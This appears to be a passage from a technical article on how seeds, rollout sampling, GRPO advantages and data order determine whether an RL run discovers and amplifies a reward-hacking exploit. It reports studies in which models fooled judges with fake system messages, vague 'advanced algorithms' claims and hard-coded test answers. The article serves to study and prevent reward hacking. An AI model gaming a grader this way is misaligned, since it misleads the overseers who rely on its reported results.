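Corr(Y, Y′) = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y) = S

*Pick and freeze estimation of sensitivity indices* (2014) credits the covariance result to the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. The result is usually called pick-freeze, after the design, which freezes X and picks new values for the rest. *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025) gives the result for any set of inputs, so two runs can also share several sources at once, and the correlation then includes interactions within the shared set. A share of variance cannot be negative, so a negative correlation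 in a real experiment comes from having too few pairs.

Pairs can also measure the total share. Here the two runs share everything except X, and each new pair gets a new setting of the other sources. If Y and Y* are the outcomes, a formula that Sáo and colleagues recommend for this purpose gives

T = E[(Y − Y*)²] / (2 Var(Y))

For a yes-or-no outcome, the squared difference is 1 when the runs disagree and 0 when they agree. If an exploit takes over in 40% of runs, the variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If changing only the prompt order reverses the result in 24% of pairs, then T = 0.24 / (2 × 0.24) = 0.5.

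### An exploit that depends on two coin flips

Suppose two fair coin flips decide whether a run learns an exploit, and that it does so only if they differ.

| | Second flip: heads | Second flip: tails |
|---|---|---|
| First flip: heads | no exploit | exploit |
| First flip: tails | exploit | no exploit |

The exploit appears in half of all runs, so Var(Y) = 1/4. It appears half the time whether the first flip is heads or tails, so E[Y | X] is always 1/2, its variance is 0, and the first flip has a first-order share of 0. With the second flip fixed at heads, changing the first flip turns the exploit on or off, so the variance is 1/4. The same is true with the second flip fixed at tails, so the first flip has a total share of 1. By symmetry, the second flip also has a first-order share of 0 and a total share of 1.

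Two experimenters could both measure correctly and reach opposite conclusions about the first flip. One who compared pairs of runs with the same first flip would find no correlation and might report that this flip is irrelevant. A colleague who fixed the second flip would find that the first completely determines the outcome.

Something similar could happen in reinforcement learning. Suppose a run learns an exploit only if it samples that exploit on one of a few vulnerable prompts during its first pass through the data. If rollout seeds depend on the step, a new shuffle gives those prompts different random numbers. No single rollout seed or shuffle would lead to the exploit in every combination, so both first-order shares would be near zero. But with either one fixed, changing the other could still determine whether the run learns the exploit.

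*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports a real case from supervised training. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small models that differed only in their starting weights and data order, then fine-tuned each on a new geometry task. Final pretraining losses fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on a kind of question absent from the fine-tuning data ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. They then combined the starting weights of ten runs with the data orders of the same ten runs. A good score came from a particular combination of the two, as a run's original score did not predict how its weights would do with other data orders, or how its data order would do with other weights.

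Experiments on image classifiers show the same pattern with far more runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 4,000 runs per condition with three sources of randomness: starting weights, data order and random alterations of the images. After 64 passes through the data, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.160 percentage points when all three sources varied and 0.158 when only the starting weights did. If the fixed seeds were typical, the starting weights have a total share of about 0.98, so the other two sources together explain only about 2% of the variance without interacting with the starting weights. Varying only the data order or only the image alterations also gave about the full spread, so all three first-order shares must be small. The sources were easier to tell apart in short runs of four passes, where varying only the starting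 weights gave a standard deviation of 0.38 points, compared with 0.45 for all three.

This happens because training amplifies almost any early difference. When a single weight was multiplied by 1.001 early in training, the changed and unchanged networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds.

Language model pretraining may behave similarly, although the evidence is thinner. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both starting weights and data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. The variances from varying each source alone are 86% and 77% of the variance from varying both, which adds up to far more than 100%. Each standard deviation comes from only five runs.

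### Freeing one source: an agent that plays Breakout

The best-known use of this design in reinforcement learning is by Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018). In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained agents to play the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. They used deep Q-learning, an algorithm that trains a network to predict the future reward of each possible action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward but sometimes explores by taking a random one. It stores its last million moves and trains the network on small random samples of them, called minibatches.

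Nagarajan and colleagues used separate random streams and deterministic GPU operations to get identical weights from repeated runs. They then trained six groups of five agents, each for 20 million time steps. Every source of randomness was fixed in one group, and one source varied in each of the others. In the environment group, the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out the new one.

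The researchers tested each agent by having it play 100 episodes, always taking the action it rated highest. Agents outside the environment group faced the same 100 starting positions. The environment group instead used the same 100 seeds for the repeated actions at every test. Differences between scores within a group therefore came from the trained networks, not from luck during the test.

| Source left free | Mean final score | Standard deviation | Relative to mean | Relative to mean, best scores |
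|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 146.7 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Exploration | 126.9 | 21.4 | 16.9% | 11.4% |
| Starting weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 43.6% | 23.6% |
| Minibatches | 132.8 | 8.9 | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| Environment | 29.0 | 10.9 | 37.7% | 26.0% |

The last column uses each agent's highest score during training, which was then a common way to report results.

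In the experiment, each of these sources was enough to make runs end differently. GPU rounding alone produced a standard deviation of 15.7 points between agents with the same starting weights and seeds. The researchers explain that the agents' experiences stayed identical for tens of thousands of steps, until the rounding errors grew large enough to change an action. After that, each agent learned from different games.

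The experiment provides much weaker evidence about which source matters most. With five runs per group and roughly bell-shaped scores, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. A standard F-test at the 5% level detects a difference between two such groups only if one standard deviation is at least 3.1 times the other. The standard deviation for starting weights was 3.0 times the one for GPU arithmetic, a difference Nagarajan and colleagues found significant at the looser 10% level. They could not establish a difference between starting weights and exploration, although one standard deviation was more than twice the other.

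The ranking also depends on which score one uses. Minibatch sampling had the smallest spread of any free source in the final scores, but in the best scores its spread was more than three times that of GPU arithmetic, mostly because one network briefly scored over 200. The environment group is hard to compare with the others because its agents were trained and tested in a harder game. Its spread relative to its mean is large partly because the mean is low. In points, its scores varied less than those of the group with only GPU noise.

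The results are not total shares, for two reasons. Nagarajan and colleagues had no group in which everything varied, so there is no Var(Y) to divide by. They also kept the other sources at one setting, while T averages over many settings. Results from a single setting can be misleading. *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024), a study of language models that learn from a few examples, attributes a standard deviation of 3.014 to data order when the other sources stay at one setting, compared with 2.244 in its reference experiment.

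The distortion was larger in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studied small agents in grid mazes and simulated robots. A language model wrote the agents' reward functions, so results could vary with both the reward function and the training seed. The experimenters varied each one while holding the other at a single value. In the robot tasks, the variance across training seeds was 124% to 440% of the total variance. A true share cannot exceed 100%, and the experimenters warn against reading these ratios as shares.

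### Sharing one source: simulated robots

In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) studied why some runs fail completely. Their agents controlled simulated robots from camera images, using an actor network to choose movements and a critic network to predict the reward those movements would bring. The researchers picked five tasks with especially high relative variance from a standard set and trained 40 agents on each. On a task where a two-legged robot has to walk, most agents did well, but a few learned nothing early on and never recovered. The average reward was 769, with a standard deviation of 350.

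Because the failures began early, the starting weights or the first experiences seemed likely causes. For each task, Bjorck and colleagues drew ten combinations of starting weights and initial experience, which an agent collects by moving at random. They started two runs from each combination and let everything else differ, including minibatches and later exploration. At each point in training, they calculated the correlation between the two runs' scores across the ten pairs. The correlations were noisy but centered on zero in all five tasks.

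By the derivation above, this estimates the combined first-order share of the starting weights and the initial experience, including any interaction between them. The researchers concluded that the results are inconsistent with some initializations being good and others bad. The results support this conclusion for large differences, but ten pairs are too few to rule out moderate ones. If the true correlation were zero, ten pairs could easily produce a value anywhere between about −0.63 and 0.63 at a given point in training. Averaging over training helps only a little, because a run's scores at nearby times are similar. The agreement between five tasks is stronger evidence, though a first-order share of 0.2 could still have gone unnoticed.

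Bjorck and colleagues also tested other explanations. When they replaced a growing share of a trained agent's actions with random ones, its reward fell gradually, so the tasks did not demand a very precise policy. Giving new agents image-processing weights from a successful run barely reduced the variance.

They found the cause in the actor's last operation, a tanh function that keeps each movement command between −1 and 1. The slope of tanh(x) is 1 − tanh²(x), which equals 1 at x = 0 but only about 0.0002 at x = 5. When the network's output becomes very large in either direction, the command stays close to 1 or −1 and the training signal nearly vanishes. On the walking task, every run seemed to start in this saturated state. Most escaped, but the failed runs stayed there.

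The most effective single fix rescales the features that feed the last layer to a fixed length, so the output cannot become extremely large. Applied to both networks, it cut the standard deviation on the walking task from 350 to 7 and raised the average reward to 962. Clipping large gradients and raising the learning rate gradually at the start, two other common ways to stabilize training, did not reduce the variance on this task. The researchers combined the rescaling with a penalty on large outputs and extra training of the image features, and later added two changes for tasks with rare rewards. Across 21 tasks, the average standard deviation fell by more than a factor of three.

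No single random source explains the failures. Once Bjorck and colleagues knew about the saturation, they could prevent most of them without finding out which random draw had kept a particular run from escaping. They tested only one type of agent, and other agents may fail for other reasons.

### Why the two studies can both be right about starting weights

Nagarajan and colleagues found a large spread when only the starting weights changed, while Bjorck and colleagues found no sign that runs with the same starting weights end up alike. These results could both occur if the starting weights had a total share of 0.8 and a first-order share of 0.05. Changing only the weights would then give, on average, 89% of the full standard deviation (the square root of 0.8), but runs sharing only their starting weights would have a correlation of just 0.05. The weights would have a large effect in combination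 with particular exploration and minibatches, but few weights would be good or bad in general.

This explanation may be wrong. Breakout and the robot tasks are different problems, the algorithms differ, and Bjorck and colleagues shared the early experience as well as the weights. Starting weights could matter more in one setting than in the other. To find out, someone would have to measure both shares on the same task.

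An experimenter can estimate both shares with a crossed grid, picking several values of X and several of Z and training one run for every combination. Differences between the average results for each value of X give the first-order share, and the spread across X within each value of Z gives the total share. With only a few values, chance still affects these averages, so the standard calculation subtracts an estimate of its effect.

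*When LLM Reward Design Fails* follows its single-setting results with such a grid, using five reward functions and five training seeds. In one maze, the reward function had a first-order share of 96%, with an interval from 66% to 100%, and the training seed had 0%. In a harder maze, the reward function's share was 50%, but the interval ran from 0% to 90%. Twenty-five runs can therefore be enough to identify the larger source when one dominates, but too few when the shares are closer.

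The residual is the variance left after subtracting both first-order shares. It contains the interaction and any noise the experimenter did not control, or only the interaction if the runs repeat exactly. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports a grid of three data draws and eight training seeds for agents that operate software. Training seeds explained at most 10% of the variance on each of three tasks, and most of the variance was in the data draws and the residual. The seeds' first-order share is therefore small, but their total share could be much larger, because part of the residual may come from seeds that do well with one data draw and badly with another.

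Precise estimates take many runs. *Statistical inference for Sobol pick freeze Monte Carlo method* (2013) reports that sensitivity analyses typically use hundreds of thousands of model evaluations, which is possible for a fast simulation but not for training runs. Small first-order shares are especially hard to estimate. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) describes an estimator that works better for shares below about 0.1, but it needs four sets of runs instead of two.

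### What each result allows one to say

Suppose an experimenter fixes everything except the prompt order, and the exploit appears in some runs but not in others. With the other sources at those values, changing the order was therefore enough to change the outcome. If runs are exactly repeatable, two runs with different outcomes prove this, because only the order differed. This does not show that prompt order causes most of the variation between ordinary runs, or that giving every run the same order would make them agree. Fixing the order removes only its first-order share of the variation, which may be zero.

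If varying one source does not change the outcome, the conclusion that it has no effect applies only to the values at which the experimenter fixed the other sources. For example, an exploit might appear only when two coin flips both come up heads. If the second flip is fixed at tails, changing the first has no effect, even though the first decides the outcome when the second is heads. Repeating the test with the other sources fixed at several different values helps catch such cases.

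A clear positive correlation between runs that share only their prompt order means that some orders make the exploit more likely regardless of the other sources of randomness. An experimenter could then look for what those orders have in common, or avoid them in later runs of the same recipe. A correlation near zero, measured over enough pairs, means that no such orders exist or that their effect is small. Prompt order may still matter in that case, because each order could help or hinder the exploit depending on which rollouts the run samples.

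GPU rounding likely has this kind of influence. It can make two otherwise identical runs diverge, so its total share may be large. But its first-order share is probably close to zero, because there is little reason to expect one pattern of rounding errors to make an exploit more likely across different prompts and rollouts.

Both shares apply only to a particular recipe and outcome. Prompt order could explain much of the variation in when an exploit takes over but almost none of the variation in whether it has done so by the end of a long run. The shares also describe variation across the whole population of runs, so they do not explain why one particular run hacked and another did not. To find out, the experimenter has to rerun the hacking run with random streams from the run that did not hack. If replacing either the prompt order or the rollout stream alone removes the exploit, the hacking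 run needed both, and responsibility cannot be divided between them as percentages.

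## Sampling of rollouts: whether the exploit is ever tried and reinforced

If none of a run's rollouts contains the exploit, training can't directly reinforce it, however high the reward would have been. Sampling is therefore the source of randomness most closely tied to whether a run discovers the exploit. GPU rounding also acts largely through sampling, by changing which rollouts a run draws.

### The chance of at least one hit

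Call a rollout that contains the exploit a hit. Let p be the probability that a single rollout is a hit, and N the number of rollouts in the run. One rollout misses with probability 1 − p, and N independent rollouts all miss with probability (1 − p)^N, so

P(at least one hit) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For small p this is close to 1 − e^(−Np), where Np is the expected number of hits. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026) uses the same formula for an agent's first success at a hard task and notes that the average wait is 1/p rollouts.

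A run with 256 rollouts per step and 200 steps has N = 51,200.

| p | Expected hits | Runs with at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 51 | practically all |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.51 | about 40% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.0005 | about 1 in 2,000 |

When p is 10⁻³, the first hit comes around step 4 on average, and every run finds the exploit. When p is 10⁻⁸, almost no run does. Repeated runs agree in both cases, and luck decides whether a run samples the exploit only at values in between. For this N, the share of runs with a hit is between 5% and 95% only if p is between about 10⁻⁶ and 6 × 10⁻⁵. Making the runs ten times as long shifts that range down by a factor of ten but doesn't widen it.

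The calculation holds p constant, but p drifts in a real run. Lyu and colleagues found that the exploits they had planted became rarer early in training unless the judge accepted them. The probability also differs between prompts. An average of 10⁻⁵ could mean that the exploit appears in one rollout in 100 on one prompt in 1,000, or in every rollout on one prompt in 100,000. The expected number of hits is the same, but in the second case most runs would never draw the vulnerable prompt.

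Measuring a small p before training takes many samples. If an exploit never appears in 4,000 samples, p could still be as high as 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence, as Lyu and colleagues calculate for their own check. At that rate, the run above would sample the exploit about 38 times. Showing that p is below 10⁻⁶ takes about three million samples, the rollouts of nearly 60 such runs.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested a faster way to estimate how often a language model with 20 billion parameters uses an exploit. The researchers started the model's reasoning with text that leads toward an exploit, counted how often an exploit followed, and weighted each one by how likely the model was to have written that text itself. At the earliest checkpoints, this estimate was 100 to 100,000 times too low, although the true rate was uncertain because about 10,000 ordinary attempts at the first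 checkpoint contained only two exploits. The method failed because most early exploits did not begin with a plan to cheat. At one early checkpoint, the reasoning in 35 of 56 exploits contained no word such as "exploit" or "bypass", and the researchers describe these exploits as looking accidental. They had trained the model on examples of exploits rather than with reinforcement learning, so exploits that emerge from reinforcement learning may look different. Even so, an estimate that can be off by a factor of 100 cannot show whether an exploit's rate falls within a band that spans a factor of 60.

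### What a hit earns depends on the rest of its group

A hit changes the policy only if it scores differently from the other rollouts in its group. With rewards of 0 or 1, if k of the G rollouts in a group earn the reward, GRPO gives each of them the advantage

A = √((G − k) / k)

In a group of 16 rollouts, a lone success has an advantage of √15 ≈ 3.9. If eight rollouts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1. If all 16 succeed, each has an advantage of 0. Many programs divide by G − 1 instead of G when they compute the standard deviation, which makes the nonzero advantages slightly smaller. A lone success then has an advantage of 3.75 in a group of 16 and 2.47 in a group of eight.

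The formula does not account for how a rollout earned its reward. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) raises this as a problem for mathematics, where a rare correct answer gets the same strong reinforcement whether the model reached it by luck or by sound reasoning. An accidental exploit is reinforced in the same way.

A hit has an advantage of zero if all the other rollouts in its group succeed honestly. If each of them succeeds with probability s, this happens with probability s^(G−1). In groups of 16, that is about 21% of hits on a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time, and 86% on one it solves 99% of the time. The number of hits that matter for discovery is therefore smaller than Np, and can be much smaller on easy prompts.

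Hard prompts have the opposite effect. *Where Groups Split* (2026) gives the probability that all rewards in a group are equal as s^G + (1 − s)^G, where s is the model's solve rate on the prompt and G is the group size. With a 5% solve rate and groups of eight, this is 66%, nearly all of it from groups in which every rollout fails. If one rollout contains a working exploit and the others in its group all fail, the exploit gets the largest possible advantage. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the problems that a model almost never solves the dead zone. In its experiments, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of a set of hard problems within 16 attempts each. On the rest, an exploit would have had no correct solutions to compete with for reward.

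An unreliable judge may accept an exploit only some of the time, so on average the exploit gains only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the other rollouts in the group. Lyu and colleagues give the expected advantage as (a − q) / √(q(1 − q)), where a is the judge's acceptance rate for the exploit and q is its acceptance rate for all of the policy's outputs. In one run, they expected a fake system message to take over because the policy produced it often. The judge accepted it 30% of the time, against 26% for all outputs, so its expected advantage was only about 0.09, and it stayed rare. Instead, a claim to have solved the problem with "advanced algorithms" took over. The judge accepted that claim about 61% of the time, which gave it an expected advantage of about 0.8.

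### How a first hit can fade

When only one rollout in a group succeeds, its large advantage produces a large but imprecise update. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) explains that the update then rests on a single rollout. There are no other successes to average out the features specific to that rollout, so the trainer makes every token in it more likely, including the phrasing, the false starts and the details of the particular problem. Only part of the update makes the exploit more likely on other prompts, and later updates, which come almost entirely from rollouts without the exploit, can undo that part.

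Two results from Lyu and colleagues are consistent with chance in sampling affecting whether an exploit is tried and reinforced. In one experiment, they trained a policy without planted exploits against the judge they expected to be most easily fooled. Only 5 of its 76,800 rollouts contained an exploit of a type they tracked, and none took over. In another, they planted two exploits in the same starting policy and repeated the run with a second seed. The same exploit took over first both times. With one seed, the second exploit, which the judge accepted more often, began to take hold 20 steps later and had replaced the first by the end of the run. With the other seed, the second exploit had already disappeared by then, although it had started out more common in that run. The seed also changed the fine-tuning data, so the sampling of rollouts may not be the only reason the runs diverged.

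A branching process, the standard model for whether a family name or a new mutation dies out, gives a sense of the odds. What follows is a model, not a measurement. Suppose each hit causes a random number of further hits before its effect wears off, with a Poisson distribution and a mean of m. If m is 1 or less, the chain that starts from a single hit always dies out. If m is above 1, the chain survives with a probability v that solves

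v = 1 − e^(−mv)

A run takes off if at least one chain survives, which has a probability of 1 − e^(−Npv). For p = 10⁻⁵ and N = 51,200, where 40% of runs have at least one hit, the model gives:

| Further hits per hit (m) | Chance that one hit's chain survives | Runs that take off |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 31% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 26% |
| 2 | 80% | 34% |

With m = 1.2, a quarter of all runs sample the exploit and then lose it. The logs of such a run would contain a rewarded exploit that later disappears. At p = 10⁻³, the losses make no difference because about 16 of the 51 expected hits start a chain that survives.

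For a rare exploit, even m = 1.2 requires a large update. If a hit raises the exploit's probability by a fraction ε for the rest of the run, it causes at most about ε times as many further hits as the run would have had anyway. At p = 10⁻⁵ the run would have had 0.5 hits, so a single update must roughly triple the exploit's probability to bring m up to 1. At p = 10⁻³, an increase of 2% is enough. One lucky rollout can therefore set off hacking with a rare exploit only if the update changes the policy a great deal. This could happen with a high learning rate, or if the exploit depends on one unlikely choice that the update makes much more likely on many prompts at once.

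### Identical runs that settle on different answers

Theorists have studied how sampling alone can lead runs to different solutions, mostly in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among a few actions and receives a reward for each choice. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) used the simplest case, with one action that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0. They trained 100 agents for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The agents in each group started with the same policy, and only the sampling of actions was random. From the smallest step size to the largest, 5%, 14% and 22% of the agents ended up choosing the action that gives 0.

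The algorithm was the natural policy gradient, which divides each update by the probability of the sampled action, so rare actions get larger updates. Policy gradient methods usually subtract a baseline from the reward, and Chung and colleagues deliberately chose a bad one, −1. Subtracting −1 adds 1 to every reward, so even the worthless action became more likely each time an agent sampled it. An agent that happened to sample it several times in a row became more likely to keep sampling it, and eventually stopped trying the other action.

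Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, made this precise with the committal rate. Suppose an agent sampled the same action at every step. The committal rate is the largest α for which the combined probability of all other actions shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α, where t is the number of steps. If that probability is about 1/t, the agent is still certain to try something else eventually. If it starts at 1/2 and halves at every step, the chance of never trying anything else is

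(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)… ≈ 0.29

Mei and colleagues proved that an algorithm can be certain of reaching the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action. The natural policy gradient has an infinite committal rate and can settle on any action with some positive probability. They also proved that an algorithm without outside information about which action is best cannot both be certain of reaching it and converge quickly. They argue that because popular methods resemble the natural policy gradient, researchers who use them have to try several seeds.

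GRPO avoids the bad baseline by subtracting the group's average reward, so it doesn't reinforce a rollout that scores below average. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that subtracting the policy's true average reward lets the natural policy gradient reach the best action, because the updates become less aggressive. But GRPO only estimates that average from a few rollouts, and training a language model is very different from the paper's setting, a bandit with a handful of actions and noise-free rewards. Neither the failures under a bad baseline nor the guarantee therefore carries over directly.

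These proofs define the best action as the one with the highest reward, so if an exploit gets more reward than honest work, a run that settles on honest work counts as a failure. An algorithm with the guarantee would eventually find the exploit, however rare it was at the start. But the guarantee covers only runs of unlimited length. Chung and colleagues prove that the ordinary policy gradient converges in their two-action problem, but they found that it could still stay near the worse action for a long time.

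### Planted keywords

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (May 2026), a post by Prime Intellect, which hosts training runs, describes experiments that varied how common an exploit was at the start. The researchers asked Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, to write a story about an ancient forest, and secretly rewarded stories that contained a particular word. They did a separate run for each word, with 100 steps and a batch size of 128. The last column below gives the expected number of stories containing the word over the whole run, assuming that the policy never changed and that the batch size counts rollouts.

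| Word | Starting rate | Steps to 50% use | Expected hits at the starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 20 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 40 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 60 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 200 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 1,000 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | 10,700 |

The post gives one result per word and mentions no seeds or repeated runs. The overall trend is too large to be luck, but smaller differences are not informative. All six starting rates are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the researchers sampled 640 stories and found "Tuesday" in one of them. In that case the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 0.004% to 0.87%, and the order of the three rarest words is uncertain. Prime Intellect reports that the relationship between starting rate and speed flattens below 1%. The evidence for this is mainly "copper" and "ocean",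 which took 45 and 44 steps, and the flattening might disappear with a second run of each. The company says such a run costs less than a dollar, so ten repeats of all six words would cost under $60.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers gave the model a list of writing rules and rewarded it for following them (the visible reward) and for using the word "silver" (the hidden reward). When the visible reward stayed near zero because a text had to pass every check to earn it, "silver" reached 50% use in 38 steps. This took 47 or 51 steps when the visible reward was at its maximum from the start, and 58 and 77 steps in two versions where the model could still get better at following the rules.

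GRPO's normalization would explain this pattern. If all the visible scores in a group of 16 are equal, the only story with "silver" gets the full advantage of 3.9, however little weight the hidden reward has. If the hidden reward makes up 20% of the total and the visible scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the same story gets about 0.9 on average, because the visible scores account for most of the spread in the group's rewards. These results too appear to come from single runs, so the gap between 38 and 77 steps is more convincing than the one between 51 and 58.

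Prime Intellect also tracked how much the hidden reward varied within groups. The variance stayed near zero at first, rose steeply as the use of "silver" climbed to about half over roughly 20 steps, and then fell back to zero. In every run that hacked, it peaked within two steps of takeoff, which the post defines as the point where use passes 50% for good. This is mostly arithmetic, because if a share h of rollouts uses the word, the variance is h(1 − h), which is largest at h = 0.5. The peak therefore marks takeoff but doesn't explain it, and comes too late to be a warning. The advantages of the k hits in a group of G rollouts add up to √(k(G − k)), so the total reinforcement of the exploit is also largest when half the group uses it, even though each hit gets the largest advantage when it is the only one.

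### Whether rare exploits are "just slow"

Prime Intellect concludes from the keyword experiments that rarity never makes an exploit safe, and that rare exploits are "just slow". But the experiments did not test exploits rare enough for a run to plausibly miss them. Even "Tuesday" should have appeared about 20 times in 12,800 rollouts at its starting rate, and the chance of it never appearing was about one in 500 million. If an exploit had a probability of 10⁻⁵ per rollout, the expected number of hits in 12,800 rollouts would be 0.13, and 88% of runs would never sample it.

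A simple growth model shows what "slow" would mean for such an exploit. Suppose each hit raises the exploit's current rate x by a fraction ε. With B rollouts per step there are Bx hits, so the rate grows by about Bεx² per step. The time it takes to grow from x₀ to x is then

t = (1/x₀ − 1/x) / (Bε)

When the starting rate x₀ is small, the time to reach 50% use is inversely proportional to it, which matches Lyu and colleagues' measurements. ε is about 4% to 6% per hit for the three rarest keywords. A rough calculation from Lyu and colleagues' runs with two planted exploits gives only 0.2% to 0.4%, perhaps because their learning rate was a hundredth of Prime Intellect's. At 5% per hit and 128 rollouts per step, an exploit with a starting rate of 10⁻⁵ would take about 15,600 steps to reach 50% use, more than 150 times the length of the keyword runs.

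The model also predicts how much luck in sampling should affect the timing. The wait for each hit is random, with a standard deviation equal to its mean, and each wait is on average shorter than the last by a factor of 1 + ε. Adding up the means and the variances gives a relative standard deviation of √(ε/(2 + ε)) for the total time, which is 16% if each hit raises the rate by 5% and 58% if each hit doubles it. Luck with the first few hits therefore matters most in recipes where a single hit changes the policy a lot. Real runs probably vary more, because they also differ in which prompts the hits fall on.

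A run may never find a rare exploit, however long it lasts. In the model, the exploit's rate never falls between hits, but a policy that gets better at honest work may become less likely to try anything else. If p starts at 10⁻⁵ and falls by 1% per step, the expected number of hits in a run of unlimited length is 128 × 10⁻⁵ / 0.01 = 0.13, and 88% of runs would never find the exploit.

Experiments with less artificial exploits give mixed results. For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI researchers trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Although the researchers had hidden hints about the exploits in the problem descriptions, the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In one run, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and part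 of that rise came from honest attempts that were faulty but passed weak tests. The researchers suspect that Qwen 3 models do not readily generalize hacking from one problem to another. In the branching model, a hit on one problem would then cause few hits on others, so m would be low. The results do not show whether the models would have learned to hack in longer runs.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, while one with 7 billion did so only after a round of fine-tuning. Once it started, the larger model hacked more often, peaking at about 96% compared with about 60% for the smaller one. How hard an exploit is to discover therefore seems to be a poor predictor of how far it will spread afterwards.

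The starting rate also doesn't fully determine how soon an exploit takes over once a run has found it, or whether it does. Deng and colleagues saw policies with a higher initial hacking rate take longer to reach onset than policies with a lower one. In their experiments where the prompt showed some of the tests, wrong programs that happened to pass those tests were fairly common at first. Programs with the expected answers written into them were much rarer but came to dominate. One possible reason is that copying answers from the prompt works the same way on every problem, so reinforcing it on one problem makes it more likely on others, whereas a wrong program that passes by luck teaches the policy little that carries over.

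### Temperature, truncation and group size

Several settings change p or N, which moves an exploit into or out of the range where chance determines the outcome. These settings are part of the recipe, so they cannot explain why two runs of the same recipe differ, but they affect how often such runs differ.

Temperature rescales the probabilities from which the policy draws each token. At temperature T, a token's probability π becomes proportional to π^(1/T). Suppose an exploit depends on two choices, each between two tokens, and each time the token it needs has a probability of 0.001 at T = 1. A rollout then has a 10⁻⁶ chance of sampling the exploit, and about 5% of runs with 51,200 rollouts would sample it at least once. At T = 1.2, the chance per rollout rises to about 10⁻⁵, and about 40% of runs would sample it. At T = 0.7, the chance per rollout falls to about 3 × 10⁻⁹, and roughly one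 run in 7,000 would sample it. A higher temperature also makes ordinary mistakes more likely, and these can make the exploit fail before it earns any reward.

Once an exploit is the policy's most likely output, raising the temperature instead makes the policy sample it less often. The fine-tuned model in *Countdown-Code* hacked 96.3% of the time when it always chose the most likely token, and 85.0% at a temperature of 1. Temperature hardly affected the model that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. A hacking rate measured at one temperature may therefore be a poor estimate of p at another.

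Truncation can remove an exploit entirely. In top-p sampling (unrelated to the p above), the engine keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.95, and discards the rest. If the honest next token has a probability of 0.97, it is the only one left. An exploit that depends on a different token at that point can't be sampled unless the policy changes or another wording leads to the same exploit. Lyu and colleagues sampled with a temperature of 1 and no truncation, so every exploit stayed possible. Someone who measures p without truncation but trains with truncation will overestimate the risk.

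Adding rollouts per prompt with the number of prompts fixed increases N, and Deng and colleagues saw earlier onsets with larger groups. Group size also matters when N is fixed. A step of 256 rollouts has the same chance of a hit whether it consists of 32 groups of eight or 16 groups of 16. But the largest possible advantage, which *sGPO* (2026) gives as √(G − 1), is 2.6 in groups of eight and 3.9 in groups of 16. On prompts that the model solves 90% of the time, 48% of hits in groups of eight would not be reinforced because every other rollout in the group also succeeds, compared with 21% in groups of 16.

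The same paper recommends a group size of about 1/p for efficient learning, where p is the chance of solving the task, so that each group has one success on average. By that rule, an exploit with p = 10⁻⁵ would need groups of 100,000. In groups of ordinary size, two rollouts that use such an exploit will almost never be in the same group, so in the dead zone each one that the grader accepts gets an advantage close to the maximum. In asynchronous training, the resulting update may also arrive several steps late.

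## Order of data and prompts

The chance that a rollout contains an exploit depends on the prompt and on the policy when the prompt is used. Since the policy changes at every step, two runs that use the same prompts in different orders will have different policies for most of them. A random shuffle and a deliberate curriculum can affect an exploit in the same ways, but most of the evidence on hacking concerns curricula.

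### Early prompts meet a more varied policy

At the start of a run, the policy usually spreads probability over many outputs, and training gradually concentrates it on fewer. Entropy measures this spread. It is high when many next tokens are plausible and close to zero when one is almost certain. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) describes how a rapid fall in entropy leaves a model less able to find new solutions. In one search agent run described in *What Broke & Why*, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

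A vulnerable prompt may therefore be more likely to produce an exploit if it comes early in training. Suppose only one prompt in the set is vulnerable, and the policy samples the exploit in 5% of rollouts on that prompt at the start of training but 0.5% at the end. A group of 16 rollouts then contains at least one exploit 56% of the time if the prompt comes first, and 8% of the time if it comes last. In a run that goes through the data once, the shuffle would largely determine whether the policy ever samples the exploit.

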